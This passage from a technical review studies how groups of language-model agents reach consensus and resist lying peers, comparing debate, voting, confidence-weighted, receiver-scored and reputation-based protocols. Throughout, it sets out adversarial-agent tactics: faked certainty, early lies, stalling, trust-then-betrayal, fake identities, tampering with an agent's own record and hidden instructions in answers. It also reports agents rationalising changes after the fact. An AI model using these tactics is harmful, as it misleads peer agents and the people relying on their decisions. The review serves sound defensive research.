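This matters for any protocol that filters reports before a language model reads them. In the earlier W-MSR example, the reviewer whose own value is 0.62 is left with 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 after filtering, and the formula gives 0.623. A language model that reads the same three numbers might write 0.623, but it might also write 0.80 or 0.40. The theorem's guarantee that the result stays within the honest range depends on W-MSR's last step being an average, so it doesn't cover an agent that generates its own answer instead. Anand and Pappas's filter worked well in tests, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

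A designer could keep the guarantee by having the model supply only the first estimate and letting software compute the average. Alternatively, the model could write its own answer, and software could move any answer outside the range of the surviving reports to the nearest value inside it. The group would then stay within the honest range, but it might never agree, since an agent could keep its old answer forever. It also could not correct a shared error. In the COVID case, this rule would have held the agents near 0.60 when they were right to be more confident.

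### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Researchers usually call repeated exchange among language models "multi-agent debate", although the agents need not take opposing sides. Debate often appears to improve accuracy, but it normally ends with a majority vote, which can improve accuracy on its own. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separate the effect of discussion from that of voting and offer a mathematical explanation of why discussion adds little.

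In their model, each agent is in effect an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. A round has two steps:

1. Every agent draws a ball at random, reports its colour as an answer and puts it back.
2. Every agent adds one ball for each answer it has received, including its own.

Suppose an agent's urn has A balls, a share p of them the correct colour, and the agent receives n answers. If its neighbours are on average as likely to be right as it is, it expects np correct answers. The expected share after the round is then

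(pA + pn)/(A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

An individual discussion can still raise or lower the agents' probability of being right. If three agents each have three correct balls out of five, each is right with probability 0.6. All three answer correctly 22% of the time, which raises that probability to 0.75, and all three answer wrongly 6% of the time, which lowers it to 0.375. The average over all outcomes remains 0.6.

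The group's majority vote doesn't improve either. Its probability of being right falls slightly, from 64.8% before any discussion to 64.2% after one round, because all three agents have now learned from the same three answers and so tend to be wrong together.

Choi and colleagues prove that the majority answer is almost certain to be right in a large enough group if the agents answer independently and the correct answer is their most likely one, even if its probability is below one-half. Their bound is loose. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, it applies only to groups of more than 100. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding copies of that model makes the wrong result more certain.

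The martingale result requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among its neighbours. This holds for identical agents in a complete network, but it can fail in a line or a ring. If the agents differ, the group's share of correct balls is still a martingale as long as every agent has the same number of balls and hears from everyone. A more important restriction is that agents only count answers. Arguments, good or bad, cannot persuade them, so the model leaves out the main reason for letting agents talk.

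Choi and colleagues don't include liars, but suppose a fourth agent joins their three and always reports the same wrong answer. An honest agent's expected chance of being right would fall from 0.60 to 0.53 after one round, 0.42 after five and 0.32 after twenty. Under repeated averaging with equal weights, it would fall to 0.14 after five rounds. The decline is slower in the urn model because the urn keeps all the earlier answers, but the chance still approaches zero over many rounds.

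### Votes with and without discussion

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to groups of five agents. The questions covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, common sense, sentence completion and human preferences. The average accuracy was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
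| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, discussion made the agents' vote less accurate, and more discussion lowered accuracy further. Much of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where the vote's accuracy fell from 99% to 67%. On common-sense questions, discussion helped Qwen slightly.

The theory predicts that the agents' average accuracy will stay the same from round to round, and on most of the question sets Qwen's average changed little between the first and fifth rounds. On formal logic, however, it fell from 49% to 40%. Accuracy also seems to stabilize only after the first exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 54% in round 1, although the same model working alone averaged 81%. The theory wouldn't predict a drop that large, so on some tasks reading peers' answers made the agents substantially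 less accurate.

Even with stronger models, discussion made little difference to the vote. With three GPT-4 agents and four sets of questions, the vote after discussion scored within about 1.5 percentage points of the vote before it. Batra and colleagues tested three newer open models and found that discussion improved on the initial vote by 1.2 points for two of them and by 0.5 for the third, which is too little to rule out chance.

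When Choi and colleagues froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, the five-round average for Qwen rose to 83%. This can't be done in practice because it requires knowing the right answers, but it shows how many correct answers agents abandon in ordinary discussion. The researchers also tried two practical versions, which encouraged agents to keep or adopt the majority's answer. These did better than ordinary discussion, but their best average was 76.3%, just below that of a plain vote.

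### When agents can check an argument

Discussion can help a great deal when agents can verify what their peers tell them. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. The agents first proposed a role for every character, then discussed the characters one at a time, revising their answers as they went. The share of puzzles that the group's vote solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six and from 3% to 36% with eight.

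These gains are far too large for the martingale model to explain. An agent that hears "Rachel must be a knight" can check the claim against what the characters said, and a valid argument should persuade more agents than an invalid one. But the design probably exaggerates the benefit of hearing from peers. Agents discussed each character separately, which gave them many more chances to reason, and the study didn't compare them with agents that reconsidered alone for as long. A stronger model, GPT-5, could also break ties, but tie-breaking can't explain the whole improvement, since individual agents' accuracy on four-character puzzles rose from 35% to 77%.

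Several papers describe conditions under which discussion would raise agents' expected accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises a proof by Hu and colleagues that this happens if at least one answer in the discussion fits the truth strongly enough. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), expected accuracy also rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confident peers are more likely to be right. Because a lying agent can claim to be confident, Lee and colleagues have the receiving agent assess confidence instead. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training agents to criticise arguments more accurately.

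An agent's ability seems to matter as well as its training. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that discussion added little to voting for Qwen2.5-3B but gave Qwen3-4B a lasting gain. The martingale is probably best seen as a baseline for agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Some agents do better than this baseline, and the arithmetic results suggest that others do worse.

### Gossip among honest models

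In *Consensus Is All You Need*, Arora (2025) describes a gossip protocol for language models from different companies. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Each model answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. Each model receives all the other models' answers and explanations.
3. A majority vote decides the final answer.

A second version replaces the vote with a randomly chosen judge, and the role rotates between rounds. In a third, models agree within small groups, and then the groups' leaders hold another round among themselves.

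Arora tested two groups of four models, with no adversaries, on a sample of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The models in the stronger group (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model) scored 82.6% to 89.4% individually and 93.3% together. Those in the weaker group scored 62.2% to 77.3% individually and 84.2% together, at about half the cost of running Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

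The stronger group scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model, making 37% fewer errors. (The paper gives 4.3 points and 10.7%, which don't match its own scores.) The cause of the improvement is unclear because Arora did not report how the models would have scored by voting without an exchange. Four models from different companies make different mistakes, so a plain vote might have done just as well.

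This protocol is also gossip only in a loose sense, since every model sees every answer. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, by Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), is closer to classic gossip. Each agent holds an opinion from 0 to 6 on whether a ship that has had all its parts replaced is still the same ship. In every round, each agent picks a random neighbour, which tries to persuade it. The agent accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. If it accepts, it moves one point towards the neighbour's opinion, and if it rejects, it moves one point away.

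Ordinary gossip keeps opinions within their starting range and preserves the group's average. Neither is guaranteed when agents can move away from a neighbour's opinion. If an agent at 3 rejects an argument from a neighbour at 4, it moves to 2, which may be outside the starting range. The average can also change, even if no agent lies. Cau and colleagues found that opinions converged more easily when agents had many neighbours with different views, as they would under averaging. But the two language models they tested behaved differently in comparable networks, so the network alone isn't enough to predict the result.

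### Pressure from a majority

An agent in a wrong majority usually does not correct itself. Wu and colleagues studied agents that began a round of discussion with the same wrong answer as most of their group. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved to the right answer in 34.4% of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right at least 97% of the time.

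Agents rarely abandoned a wrong majority, but these changes improved the group's final accuracy more than any other kind, and they mattered most on the hardest puzzles. Other things being equal, groups that started without a clear majority got about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right.

Batra and colleagues also found that initial majorities tended to prevail among three copies of a model. When a group started with a two-to-one split and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% of those whose members reconsidered alone.

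Unanimity of this kind is weak evidence. If ρ is the correlation between agents' being right or wrong, three agents are worth

3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This is 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For questions on which the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of discussion reduced three agents to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters. Agents that reconsidered alone were still worth between 1.70 and 2.10.

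An adversary gains the most from lying in the early rounds. Once it has helped make a wrong answer the majority view, it can stop lying, because the honest agents will usually keep that answer and repeat it to one another.

### What in a message changes an agent's mind

Batra and colleagues also measured how much the final answer and the reasoning in a peer's message each influence the reader. They removed one or the other and observed how far the reader's preference moved towards the peer's answer. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the two parts' combined effect for Qwen3.5-9B and 60% for Gemma-4-E4B.

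A defence that filters peers only by their reported numbers ignores their arguments, which are the more persuasive part of each message. In the code review, a liar could report an unremarkable 0.65 and attach a false argument that the library is dangerous. The number would pass the filter, and the argument might then lower everyone's next estimate.

The supposed source of a message matters too. The researchers described a peer as having a strong or a poor track record, and as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. They then compared how likely the reader was to choose the peer's answer relative to its own earlier one. The table shows how much each change multiplied that ratio:

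| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Same text presented as the reader's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Agents gave more weight to a peer's track record than to its status, which is reassuring, but these records were only claims in a prompt, so anyone who can write the description can gain the influence. The last row suggests a more serious attack, in which an intruder alters an agent's record of its own previous answer. This would influence the agent more than sending it the same text as a peer.

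Agents' explanations do not reliably show why they changed their minds. In another test, agents had to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that ended up changing their original answer, this forced answer already matched the final one in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% among agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that agents write after hearing from peers therefore seems to justify a choice they have already made.

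### Agents that argue but don't move

These models all had 8 to 10 billion parameters. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) used stronger ones, including Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Groups of two or three discussed 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls.

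Instructions changed how often the agents expressed agreement, but the agents rarely changed their choices. They strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of their peers' messages, depending on the group, when told to look for common ground, and with 10% to 19% when told to challenge their peers. Yet in two-member groups they switched to a different option in only 4% to 5% of turns, and across all groups they ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

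Agents seldom switched partly because they often had nothing to argue about. Without any instruction on tone, they strongly agreed with most of what they read. In pairs of different models, an agent whose peer had disagreed with it switched in roughly one turn in nine, a higher rate but still a low one. Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The other agent then changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the same discussions without the instruction.

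The questions were matters of opinion, on which an agent has less reason to defer than on arithmetic, so it is too early to conclude that stronger models resist pressure in general. If the result also holds for factual questions, stronger models would be difficult for a liar to manipulate because they hardly change their judgments. For the same reason, they would learn little from honest peers and would act as stubborn members in an averaging protocol.

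### Groups that never finish

A protocol has liveness if it always eventually reaches a decision. Groups of language-model agents can lack liveness even when the agents have no reason to disagree. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, most groups without adversaries failed, and the success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

Warning agents that there might be adversaries made them less successful in games that had none. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of these games when its prompt did not mention adversaries and in 59.1% when the prompt included the warning. Games with the warning also took about twice as long to reach agreement. Suspicion may be only part of the reason, because the warning prompt gives two conflicting conditions for winning. One line requires all agents to propose the same number, while another requires this only of the honest ones. An agent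 that followed the first line would have to wait for a suspected liar to agree.

The researchers then added one to four real adversaries to eight honest agents, all using Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games per setting. Even one adversary greatly reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time. They seldom stopped on a false result, where the honest agents held different numbers or shared a number that none of them had started with.

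This doesn't rule out adversaries producing false results. They were prompted to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as a win, so stalling was an obvious strategy. An adversary instructed to steer the group towards a particular number might behave differently. The voting rule also made stalling easy, because two-thirds of all agents, including the adversaries, had to vote to stop. With eight honest agents and four adversaries, stopping takes eight votes, so if the adversaries never vote to stop, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

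The harm a stall does depends on what happens when the reviewers reach no decision. If their code runs only after they agree, an attacker can block it just by stalling. If it runs automatically at a deadline, a stall helps an attacker who wants it to run.

These games used models from one family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and apparently no one has published a repeat with stronger models. Without adversaries, however, the task doesn't require a language model's judgment, because every agent sees every number. If software made each agent adopt the lowest starting number, every game would succeed after one round.

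## Deciding which peers to believe

A liar's effect on a group depends on how much weight the honest agents give it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* derives conditions for safety which imply that limiting the attacker's weight protects the group considerably. But honest agents don't know who the attacker is. They have to judge each peer by some sign of reliability, and an attacker can try to fake any sign they use. Researchers have tried four:

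| Source of trust | What the group relies on | How a liar gains trust |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's confidence | Senders report it truthfully | Claims to be certain |
| The receiver's own assessment | The receiver can tell good answers from bad ones | Writes a convincing falsehood |
| Separate evaluators | Most evaluators are honest and competent | Corrupts or convinces the evaluators |
| Past performance | Agents will go on behaving as before | Behaves well, then attacks |

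### The sender's confidence

If agents are usually right when they feel sure, a group can improve its answers by listening to its most confident members. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a protocol on this principle called CP-WBFT, for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance". It has three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1.
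2. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one version, the model states its confidence. In the other, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is right. The researchers trained classifiers on answers they had already graded, and the best ones correctly assessed about 85% of mathematics answers and 93% to 95% of safety judgments.

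In the main test, six of the seven agents were called "Byzantine", and a complete network using the classifier still answered every question correctly. These six were copies of a weaker model that followed the protocol and didn't lie, and the researchers had picked ten questions per task on which that model did badly. In the classifier tests, the initial accuracy was exactly one in seven, as it would be if the strong agent got every question right and the weak ones got every question wrong. The result shows that a group can find its one competent member when confidence tracks competence, but it provides little evidence about whether a group can resist liars.

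Stated confidence was less reliable even when no agent lied. When agents judged whether requests were safe to answer, using stated confidence raised accuracy in a complete network only from 26% to 30%.

A liar can defeat the stated version by always claiming a confidence of 1. Suppose six honest reviewers say "don't run the code" with confidence between 0.80 and 0.95, and one liar says "run it" with confidence 1. In a complete network, all six switch to the liar's answer in step 2. Even if they didn't, the liar would win in step 3, which picks the answer with the highest average confidence regardless of how many reviewers gave it. The breakdown point is therefore zero, as it is for plain repeated averaging, but here the liar needs only one round.

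Lee and colleagues tried this attack on CP-WBFT. One adversary joined four strong agents and two weak ones in a complete network. On 30 common-sense questions, the strong agents' (GPT-5) accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of agents using a small reasoning model fell from 78% to 0%.

The classifier would be harder to fool if receivers could run it themselves, but it needs access to the internals of the sender's model. When the sender belongs to another company, the receiver has to trust the sender to run the classifier and report the result, so a dishonest sender could again report 1.

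### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues' own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. In every round, it then does the following:

1. **Exchange.** It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. **Score.** It gives each neighbour's answer a score from 0 (clearly incorrect) to 1 (clearly correct). The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently and compare the result with the proposed answer.
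3. **Filter.** It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. **Refine.** It reads the remaining answers, with the highest scores first, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with high scores but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

The agent then scores its new answer for use in the next round. With n agents and T rounds, the protocol takes n(1 + 2T) model calls. Seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

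Unlike W-MSR, SAC discards only the lowest-scoring answers, since it uses a high score as a sign of quality. It therefore does not protect an agent from a false answer that gets a high score.

The scoring step is also open to attack. The agent scores all its neighbours' answers in a single call, before the filter acts, so an instruction hidden in one answer might change the scores of the others. The prompt also requires step-by-step work but allows only a number as the reply, so a model that can't reason privately before replying has nowhere to do the work.

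### What the filter guarantees

Lee and colleagues prove that an agent never keeps an answer that it scores lower than every reliable agent's answer. The proof assumes that at most F of the agent's neighbours are unreliable, and it counts weak agents as unreliable along with adversaries.

To see why, suppose a reliable agent receives an answer that it scores below every reliable agent's answer. That answer then scores below the receiver's own, so the filter can remove it. Only unreliable neighbours can send answers that score this low, and there are at most F of them, so the filter removes all such answers.

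The argument holds only if the receiver is reliable. A weak agent that scores its own wrong answer at 0.2 will keep a liar's answer that it scores at 0.3, even if it scores every reliable answer at 0.9.

The guarantee is sound for a reliable receiver, but it concerns the scores answers receive, not whether they are true. Suppose a reviewer scores its own answer 0.60 and receives six others, with F = 3. It scores the five honest ones 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, and a liar's well-written falsehood 0.90. The filter discards the three lowest-scoring answers, all of them honest, and puts the lie at the top of the list for the next prompt. The guarantee still holds, because the lie's score is above the lowest honest score of 0.40.

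A second guarantee is that, if the network is (F + 1)-robust, each agent's filter keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and there is always some agent whose information can still reach everyone. However, the proof does not show that this agent is honest.

### Testing the receiver's judgment

The main tests ran for six rounds with F = 3 and, except in the last one below, used the same mix of seven agents as before. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after the exchange in a complete network:

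| Questions | Strong model | SAC | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| 100 other competition problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25 (competition problems), three adversaries | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

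SAC protects strong agents far better than CP-WBFT does. It also helped the weak agents, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. After the exchange, a majority vote of the honest agents was right on 74.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 47.2% under CP-WBFT.

Lee and colleagues do not report how accurate a vote on the agents' first answers would have been, so the tests don't show whether the exchange was worthwhile. In four of the five tests above, the strong agents ended slightly less accurate than they began.

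In the HMMT test, all four GPT-5.6-sol agents solved every problem at the start. They made up a majority of the seven agents, so the published figures imply that a plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93% of the problems. The defence limited the damage from the exchange, but the group would have done better by voting at the start.

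Discussion can be more useful when the honest agents start with more errors. In a smaller test on 30 problems, four GPT-4o-mini agents faced three adversaries. When the adversaries were never right, the honest agents' average accuracy rose from about 83% to 92%. The paper again gives no result for an initial vote.

The adversary was also easy to spot. In each round, it claimed full confidence and sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to a different question, rather than arguing for a plausible wrong answer. This attack exploits the weakness of CP-WBFT, but SAC doesn't use the claimed confidence, and an agent that can solve the problem has little reason to score an unrelated answer highly.

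Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this one behaviour, groups of seven or nine agents, and single replies without tools. All the questions had answers that could be marked right or wrong. They also warn that an overconfident weak agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong however good its neighbours are.

### Separate evaluators

A group can also leave the scoring to agents that didn't write the answers. This is how Jo and Park avoid the leader-based voting described at the start of the report. Their system, DecentLLMs, divides the agents into workers and evaluators:

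1. Each worker answers the question alone and sends its answer to all the evaluators. A broadcast protocol ensures that every evaluator gets the same version.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for consistency with known facts, absence of invented facts, fit to the instructions, fit to the context and sound logic.
3. The evaluators send one another their scores, again by a protocol that prevents equivocation.
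4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of the score lists, which is the list with the smallest total distance to all the others. The answer with the highest result wins.

Since all honest evaluators work from the same lists, they choose the same answer. This removes the need for a leader, but it isn't gossip, because workers never revise their answers and every evaluator sees everything.

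On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two leader-based schemes, but they estimated those scores instead of running the schemes. They assumed the leader's answer would be about a third of the way down the evaluators' ranking in one scheme and halfway down in the other. The comparison therefore mainly shows that answers near the top of the ranking were right more often than those in the middle. It doesn't show that evaluators beat a simple vote among the workers.

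To test resistance to lying, the researchers took one question with eight honest evaluators and added as many as seven dishonest ones. Each liar gave full marks to a dishonest worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six liars but chose the dishonest worker's answer with seven.

Jo and Park set the limit at six dishonest evaluators out of 15, although seven would still be a minority. The published totals suggest that a simpler rule, taking the median, would have withstood a seventh. The honest evaluators gave the best correct answer between 66 and 100 points and the dishonest answer between 0 and 39. With eight honest evaluators, the median total must lie within the honest range, so the correct answer would have scored at least 66 and the dishonest answer at most 39.

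The geometric median is probably weaker here because it works with lists of five scores. Seven identical lists all pull it towards the same point, whereas eight honest lists that disagree pull it in somewhat different directions and partly cancel out.

Honest evaluators can also be wrong. On the same question, with only one dishonest evaluator, a wrong answer from an honest worker scored 83.0 and a correct one scored 55.6. The winning answer was correct, but its score of 88.2 was only about five points higher than the wrong answer's. The dishonest answers were easy to recognise because Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

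Someone also has to choose the evaluators. In these tests, the evaluators included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while the workers were models with at most 27 billion parameters. A group that has several stronger models it trusts might do better to ask them the question directly.

### A record of past performance

Instead of judging each answer from scratch, a group can trust the agents that have been right before. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score, which usually starts at 0.5. For each question:

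1. The agents answer and may discuss the question.
2. A coordinator, itself a language model, reads the answers and the credibility scores and writes the final answer.
3. A judge gives that answer a reward r between −1 and 1.
4. The judge also estimates c_i, agent i's share of responsibility for the answer.
5. The system updates agent i's credibility C_i.

The published update rule is

C_i(t) = C_i(t−1) × (1 + η c_i r)

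where η controls how fast credibility changes. An agent gains from contributing to a good answer and loses from contributing to a bad one. In the paper's worked examples, however, the changes depend on how far c_i is above or below the average share. With five agents, one with a 20% share keeps its score, whatever the result.

This can protect an agent that deserves blame. In one example, the group gave the wrong answer C. One agent had answered C throughout, but the judge gave it a share of exactly 20%, and the agent kept its score, which was the highest in the group.

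The record also changes slowly. In the same example, two agents that each had a 40% share of the blame lost about 2% of their credibility. At that rate, an agent would have to contribute to about 34 wrong answers before its credibility halved.

The main tests used two honest agents and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, credibility scoring beat every alternative. Its accuracy stayed near 31% with one to four adversaries in a group of five, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring.

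In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked even when most voters were adversaries, because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, either as a tactic or because the honest agents had persuaded them. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may be harder to persuade.

The system depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model cut the best group's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, although it had a reference solution and a set of tests. A single agent scored 32% on these tasks before discussion, while the coordinator scored only 12% to 16% afterward.

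The judge and the coordinator are also central parties that everyone has to trust. They keep the record, and the agents never see their own shares of responsibility. A dishonest judge can set any agent's credibility to any level.

Agents can keep their own records instead. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps a private table of its peers' reputations. It also uses reports from selected witnesses, but gives them less weight than its own experience. This reduces the effect of liars that praise one another, but each agent learns about its peers more slowly because it relies mostly on its own experience.

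### Earning trust and then betraying it

All such records assume that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. In an example from *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven honest agents solve a geometry problem correctly and three trusted agents all submit the same wrong answer. The three win a weighted vote if each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent. They could earn that weight by answering honestly until a question came up that was worth lying about.

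How much damage they can do then depends on how the record works. In the Beta reputation system, a standard method from 2002, an agent with g good results and b bad ones has a trust score of

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

An agent with 20 good results scores 95%. After five betrayals in a row it still scores 78%, more than a newcomer's 50%.

Capping trust reduces the advantage of a long record. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the Beta system to language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly. The model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the scores, which stay between 1/12 and 11/12. Under that cap, three highly trusted liars would have a total weight of at most 2.75, so seven newcomers with a total weight of 3.5 would outvote them. The cap helps less if the liars have also damaged the honest agents' records.

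Zhang and colleagues argue that reputation is especially hard to measure in a debate. A buyer can see whether a seller delivered the goods, but no one can see how much each debating agent contributed to the group's answer, and a wrong answer may look reasonable. Their system, MiniRep, therefore combines each agent's record with an assessment of its current answer. The assessment is based on agreement with the other answers, a small language model's judgment and signs of manipulation. A poor assessment reduces an agent's weight even if its record is good.

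The tests had ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks of each kind. The agents did not discuss their answers, so the tests measured only how well each method combined the answers. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 62% under attack, compared with 54% for the best of seven alternatives. On programming tasks where the attackers first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight settings and tied in two, but its lead was one to three tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

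Without attacks, however, a plain majority vote was the best of the alternatives on three of the four measures, ahead of all four standard reputation systems. Weighting votes by past performance can therefore give attackers another target without making the group more accurate.

An agent can also earn trust on one kind of task and use it on another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study systems that keep a separate score for each skill. Agents often have few results for a particular skill, so the system borrows evidence from related ones. If an agent has n results with an average of m on the skill in question, and n′ results with an average of m′ on a related skill, its score is

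(n m + β n′ m′)/(n + β n′)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the related skill counts. If the agent has never used the skill in question, n is zero and β cancels out, leaving m′. One perfect result on an easy related task therefore gives it a perfect score on the hard one, however small β is.

In a simulated attack, this made the system send tasks to an incompetent agent. The average loss in competence, compared with choosing the best agent every time, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

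Xia and Wang's best defence is to borrow evidence only for agents with at least one result on the skill in question. This limits the attack but doesn't stop it. If β is 0.1, an agent with 100 perfect results on the easy task and one complete failure on the hard one still scores 10/11, or 91%, on the hard task.

These calculations assume that software can verify every result. When agents rate one another's work, they can also lie about the results. And an agent that has ruined its record may be able to start again under a new name.

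### Persuading the receiver

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested an adversary that tried to be convincing, unlike those in the tests of SAC and DecentLLMs. For each problem, they changed the correct answer slightly to produce a plausible wrong one, then told the adversary to commit to the wrong answer, give brief reasons for it and express no doubt.

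In the main experiment, three agents discussed hard mathematics problems for five rounds. The researchers compared a group of three Llama-3.1-70B agents with groups in which a different model, gpt-oss-120b, took the third place as either an honest peer or an adversary. The first two rows below describe the honest agents' first chance to revise:

| | Three Llama agents | Third agent honest | Third agent adversarial |
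|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 12% | 42% | 44% |
| Share of changes that ended on a wrong answer | 89% | 35% | 90% |
| Final accuracy of honest agents | 42% | 71% | 22% |

The middle row alone would suggest that the adversary did almost no harm, because 90% is hardly worse than 89%. But the Llama agents rarely changed their answers when left to themselves. With the adversary present, they changed them more than three times as often, and nearly always ended up wrong. Their final accuracy fell by about half. (The 71% in the middle column apparently includes the honest newcomer's own answers, so the benefit to the Llama agents may be smaller than it looks.)

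GPT-4.1 agents showed the same pattern with smaller differences. When they changed their answers, they ended on a wrong one 74% of the time in the original group, 59% with an honest newcomer and 76% with an adversarial one.

These agents used ordinary debate without a filter, so the experiment doesn't show that SAC would fail, but it does suggest that a confident argument for a nearly correct answer is a much harder test than an answer to a different question. It also shows that a receiver can be misled even when an answer is checkable in principle. Mathematics problems have definite solutions, but an agent that can't reliably solve a problem may also miss the error in someone else's solution.

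A good peer can prevent some of the damage an adversary causes. A group of three Llama agents, one of them adversarial, lost 31% of the problems that both honest agents had first solved. When Nilayam and colleagues replaced one of the honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b, the loss fell to 6%. Again, the new agent's own answers count towards the result.

### Questions the receiver cannot check

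A receiver judges a peer's claims best when it can check them, as with the logic puzzles described earlier. Reviewers can't check some claims about code, such as that the library's maintainer is likely to sell out to criminals or that a patch will cause trouble in two years. For these, the receiver can only ask whether the argument sounds right.

In such cases, a SAC score measures plausibility, and a skilled liar can make a false answer plausible. An honest agent that reports its doubts may score lower than a liar that sounds certain. More rounds could then spread the false answer, because each agent that accepts it passes it on as its own, and its neighbours score it highly because it is plausible.

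The results for MiniRep mostly fit this pattern. Its assessment of current answers helped most in mathematics. The researchers also tested it on labelling the emotions in short comments, where people often disagree. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct labels, MiniRep scored 33.9% under attack, below the best alternative's 34.9%, but it led by about 1.6 points on a measure that required exactly the right labels.

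Receivers can also look for signs of manipulation instead of judging whether a claim is true. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that uses a small language model to assess how trustworthy each message is. In groups of four with three compromised agents, it detected over 70% of the malicious messages for every type of attack. That would stop many crude attacks, but a false claim in a calm, well-argued message may contain no sign of manipulation.

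When nobody can check a claim, the number of agents that reached it independently may be better evidence than the quality of any one argument. A simple vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion, gives a liar no chance to persuade the others. But a liar that controls enough of the voters can still decide the result.

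## False identities and copies of one model

All these methods assume at most F Byzantine members, but a liar can raise the actual number of Byzantine members by joining more than once. The seven reviewers, two of them liars, are just enough to meet the 3F + 1 bound. If one liar registers again under a new name, three of the eight members are Byzantine, which is too many. The honest agents don't know this and still discard only two reports from each end.

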